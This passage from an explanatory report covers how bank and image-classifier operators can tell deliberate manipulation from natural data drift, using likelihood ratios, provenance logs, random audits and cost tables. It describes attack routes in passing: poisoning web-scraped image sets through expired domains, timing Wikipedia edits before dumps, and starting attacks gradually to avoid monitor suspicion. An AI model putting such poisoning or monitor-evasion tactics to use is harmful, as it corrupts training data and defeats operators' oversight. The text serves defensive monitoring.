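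The ratio also depends on which natural shift is the alternative. At the rates given earlier for the layer-based image detector, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by at least 16 if the only alternative is a change in brightness, but by no more than 1.3 if it is pixelation. An operator who uses one false-alarm rate for every natural shift will overestimate the odds of an attack in some cases and underestimate them in others.

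Repeated alarms can be misleading too. Three independent alarms from the weaker test would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to about 61%. But if a camera's lens is dirty, every batch from that camera may set off the test for the same reason. The second and third alarms then add little evidence, and the probability stays near 5%.

### What a silent monitor proves

In the weaker case, the test misses 58 or 59 of the 100 attacks. These are among about 9,200 batches that raise no alarm, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of an attack only from 1% to 0.6%. With the first pair of rates, the probability would fall to about 1 in 23,000, but those rates are for an attacker who ignores the test and alters every image in the batch.

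Some changes never cause an alarm. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated several kinds of drift in about 590,000 card transactions, with fraud labels unavailable for periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of monitors that needed no labels detected every simulated shift in the input features but missed changes that affected only the relation between features and fraud. The simulations included no attacks, but Solozobov points out that fraudsters exploit this weakness by keeping their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones.

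Estimates of a model's accuracy can be falsely reassuring during such a period. One common method calculates accuracy from the model's own confidence, so if the model reports 90% confidence in each decision, the estimated accuracy is 90%. According to Solozobov, this method typically overestimates performance after the relation between features and fraud has changed, because the model's confidence stays high while it makes more mistakes.

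Besides waiting for customers to report fraud, banks have to test any new software before they use it. Solozobov says the combined delay can reach six months or more. During that time, a dashboard showing no alarms is very weak evidence against changes that don't affect the inputs.

### When attack rates change

The starting odds are often the least reliable part of the calculation. A bank can estimate them from its past investigations, but those records omit undetected attacks, and the attack rate may have changed since.

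Attack rates can change quickly. On 3 November 2026, the chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, although experts had not yet seen more attackers exploiting software flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Anyone who had relied on the earlier assessment would have used a rate that was already out of date.

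These warnings concern attacks on organizations' computer systems in general. They give a bank good reason to review its estimated rate of attacks on its fraud classifier, but they don't provide a new figure. In the table, when the attack rate rises from 1% to 5%, the probability that the weaker test's alarm signals a real attack rises from 5% to 22%, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several plausible rates.

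The likelihood ratio can also change. The NCSC describes current attack tools as noisy and easy to detect, but warns that later ones may be stealthier. If they are, a smaller share of attacks will cause alarms, even as the number of attacks grows.

### Evidence that the sender does not control

When the monitored data don't change the odds of manipulation versus natural shift, operators need evidence from another source. The most useful evidence is hard for data suppliers to alter.

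A bank's servers record when each payment arrived and which connection it used, and customers cannot edit these records. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint guide by security agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends keeping a similar record of where each item of AI training data came from and who changed it. The database should accept new entries but never allow changes to old ones, and digital signatures should make tampering visible.

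A signature shows who approved the data, but not whether the data are true. If an employee takes a bribe to enter false records, or a thief steals the employee's signing key, the signature will still be valid. Records can also have gaps. Participants in the NIST workshops described difficulties with keeping logs for systems spread over many machines, so a missing login record may mean that nobody logged in or that one server failed to send its log.

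The history of an account or data source often helps more. Suppose an alarm from the weaker test puts the probability of an attack at 5%, and the bank then finds that most of the unusual payments come from accounts less than a week old. If this is true of seven in ten attacks but only one in ten natural shifts, the finding multiplies the odds of an attack by 7 and raises the probability to about 27%. The bank needs the figure for natural shifts as well as the one for attacks because the popular concert from the first section could also bring in many new customers.

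An attacker can buy a data source that has a long, clean history. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses instead of copies of the images. If the owner of a website lets its domain name expire, anyone can buy the name and put different images at the old addresses. The NSA guide reports that an attacker can often poison a collection this way for about $1,000, and sometimes for only $60. The people who compile the list can make the switch detectable by publishing a hash of each image, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does.

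How abruptly a change happens is a weaker clue to its cause than it appears. The same guide says that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones an attack, but it also lists innocent causes that can act abruptly, such as a data supplier switching from miles to kilometers or a merger changing which files employees open.

The rule also becomes less reliable once attackers know about it. Suppose 80% of attacks and 40% of natural shifts begin abruptly. An abrupt start doubles the odds of an attack, and a gradual start divides them by three. An attacker who begins gradually therefore looks less suspicious than if the operators had ignored timing.

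A match with a known schedule may be more informative. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month, and many AI developers train on them. Someone who inserts false text just before a copy is made can get it into the training data before other editors remove it. According to the NSA guide, analysts showed that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A burst of edits just before a copy is therefore suspicious, though a news event could also cause one.

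Operators can also ask who benefits. If a fraud classifier starts to approve more payments to only one shop, the owner of that shop has a motive. But natural changes benefit people too, and some attackers only want to cause disruption or make a competitor look guilty. Searching for a beneficiary after the fact is especially risky. If a bank checks 1,000 shops for a gain so large that it would happen by chance once in 1,000 cases, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one even if no one is manipulating the model. It should then check whether the same shop also gains in next week's data.

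Independent sensors and sources help because an attacker has to deceive all of them. For data collected from the web, the NSA guide suggests trusting an image's caption only if the caption appears on many different sites. This fails if the sites copy from each other. If two independent sources each have a 10% chance of repeating a false claim, the chance that both repeat it is 1%, but if both use the same supplier, that chance is still 10%.

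Random audits can find harmful changes that don't alter the inputs. The bank picks some accepted payments at random and asks the cardholders whether they made them. Thieves cannot know in advance which payments the bank will check. However, small audits can miss rare problems. If 1% of accepted payments are fraudulent, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the share is 0.1%, the bank needs a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

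An audit can give wrong answers, for example when customers deny purchases they made. Even a correct answer shows only that a payment was fraudulent, not that the thief tried to influence the classifier. Rao and colleagues also report that correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable, so operators have to decide where an audit would be most useful.

### Checking the monitor and locating the change

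*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. After an alarm, the order in which operators run their checks matters, because some take minutes and others take weeks.

Anyone investigating an alarm should check the monitor first, since a fault there can make every later step pointless. Useful checks include whether the number of scores matches the number of inputs, whether anyone has recently changed the software, and whether the threshold suits current traffic. In Leong's experiments, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic until recalibration. If false alarms increased as much for the stronger test in the table, the probability of an attack after an alarm would fall from 50% to about 16%.

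Simple rules can expose faults in the data pipeline. Leest and colleagues describe checks on whether data are complete, recent and consistent, including rules that the value in one column must determine the value in another. If each postal code belongs to one city, for example, a sudden rise in mismatches suggests a failed database job. Passing the check does not rule out manipulation, because a thief who enters a false address can choose a city and postal code that match.

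The next step is to find where the change is. Xin and colleagues warn that overall measures of drift can hide changes in small groups or high-risk content. Suppose a bank normally holds back 50 payments a day, including two gift card purchases, and the daily total has a standard deviation of 7. If held gift card purchases rise to 12 and nothing else changes, the total rises to 60, which is within normal variation. But the increase is about seven times the standard deviation for held gift card purchases alone.

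The bank should use a stricter threshold for each group it checks, as with tests on many features. It should also find out where the unusual data entered the system. If all of that data came through one payment app, the company behind the app may know about a recent update.

### Comparing explanations and gathering evidence

Once the operators know where the change is, they can write down what each explanation predicts. The table gives an example for a rise in unusual card payments.

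| Explanation | Accounts involved | Start of the change | Result of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets for a concert go on sale | Mostly old, with some new | When sales open | Customers confirm the payments |
| A database job fails | All kinds | When the job runs | Customers confirm the payments |
| Thieves test the classifier | Mostly new or stolen | Whenever the thieves choose | Cardholders deny many payments |

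An audit separates the thieves from the other two explanations but does not separate the concert from the failed job. The start time is the better clue for telling those two apart. If no available record separates two explanations, the operators should look for a new kind of evidence or accept that they cannot determine the cause.

It is best to decide in advance what counts as a significant change. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that monitoring needs a baseline and "deviation thresholds" that trigger a review or correction. A team that chooses its threshold after seeing the data can easily pick one that supports its first suspicion.

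Operators should first collect evidence that may soon disappear, even if other evidence would be more informative. Servers often delete detailed logs after a few weeks, while account opening dates will still be available next year. Operators should save a copy of the logs where the people under suspicion, including employees, cannot change it. They may also need legal advice because, according to Rao and colleagues, activity logs can contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent.

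### Choosing a response before the cause is known

Operators often have to act before they are sure of the cause. A response that works tolerably well under either cause can then be better than the ideal response to the more likely one. The table gives invented costs for a bank, in thousands of dollars.

| Response | Cost if the shift is natural | Cost if it is an attack | Average cost at a 5% chance of attack | Average cost at a 50% chance of attack |
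|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the new data at once | 0 | 500 | 25 | 250 |
| Block all unusual payments | 100 | 20 | 96 | 60 |
| Freeze retraining while people review the riskiest payments | 15 | 60 | 17 | 38 |

Freezing is never the best choice once the cause is known, but it has the lowest average cost for any probability of attack between about 3% and 68%. The bank therefore doesn't need to settle whether the probability is 5% or 50% before it acts.

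Blocking makes sense at a lower probability of attack when an attack could do much more damage. If an attack during the freeze would cost $5 million instead of $60,000, blocking would be cheaper than freezing at any probability above about 1.7%. A company whose safety classifier screens questions about biological weapons may reasonably restrict suspicious requests on much weaker evidence than a bank needs to block a grocery purchase.

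The NSA guide recommends a similar pause for training data. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, developers should abort the run and audit the whole database for changes. They can do this before they know whether an attacker or a software fault caused the failure.

A freeze should have a deadline. The NSA guide warns that small losses of accuracy from drift can grow into large ones that are increasingly difficult to correct. An attacker who wants the bank to keep an outdated model could also set off alarms to prolong the freeze. To avoid this, the bank can keep retraining on a small set of payments that it chose at random and checked with customers, and save the previous model in case it needs to switch back.

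After the review, the bank should record the cause it found, or that it could not find one. These records provide the starting odds for the next alarm. If the bank counts every unexplained case as natural, it will probably underestimate how common attacks are. It can avoid this by reporting a range. If 2 of 100 alarms are confirmed attacks and 3 are unexplained, attacks account for between 2% and 5% of the alarms, provided that the other 95 diagnoses are right.
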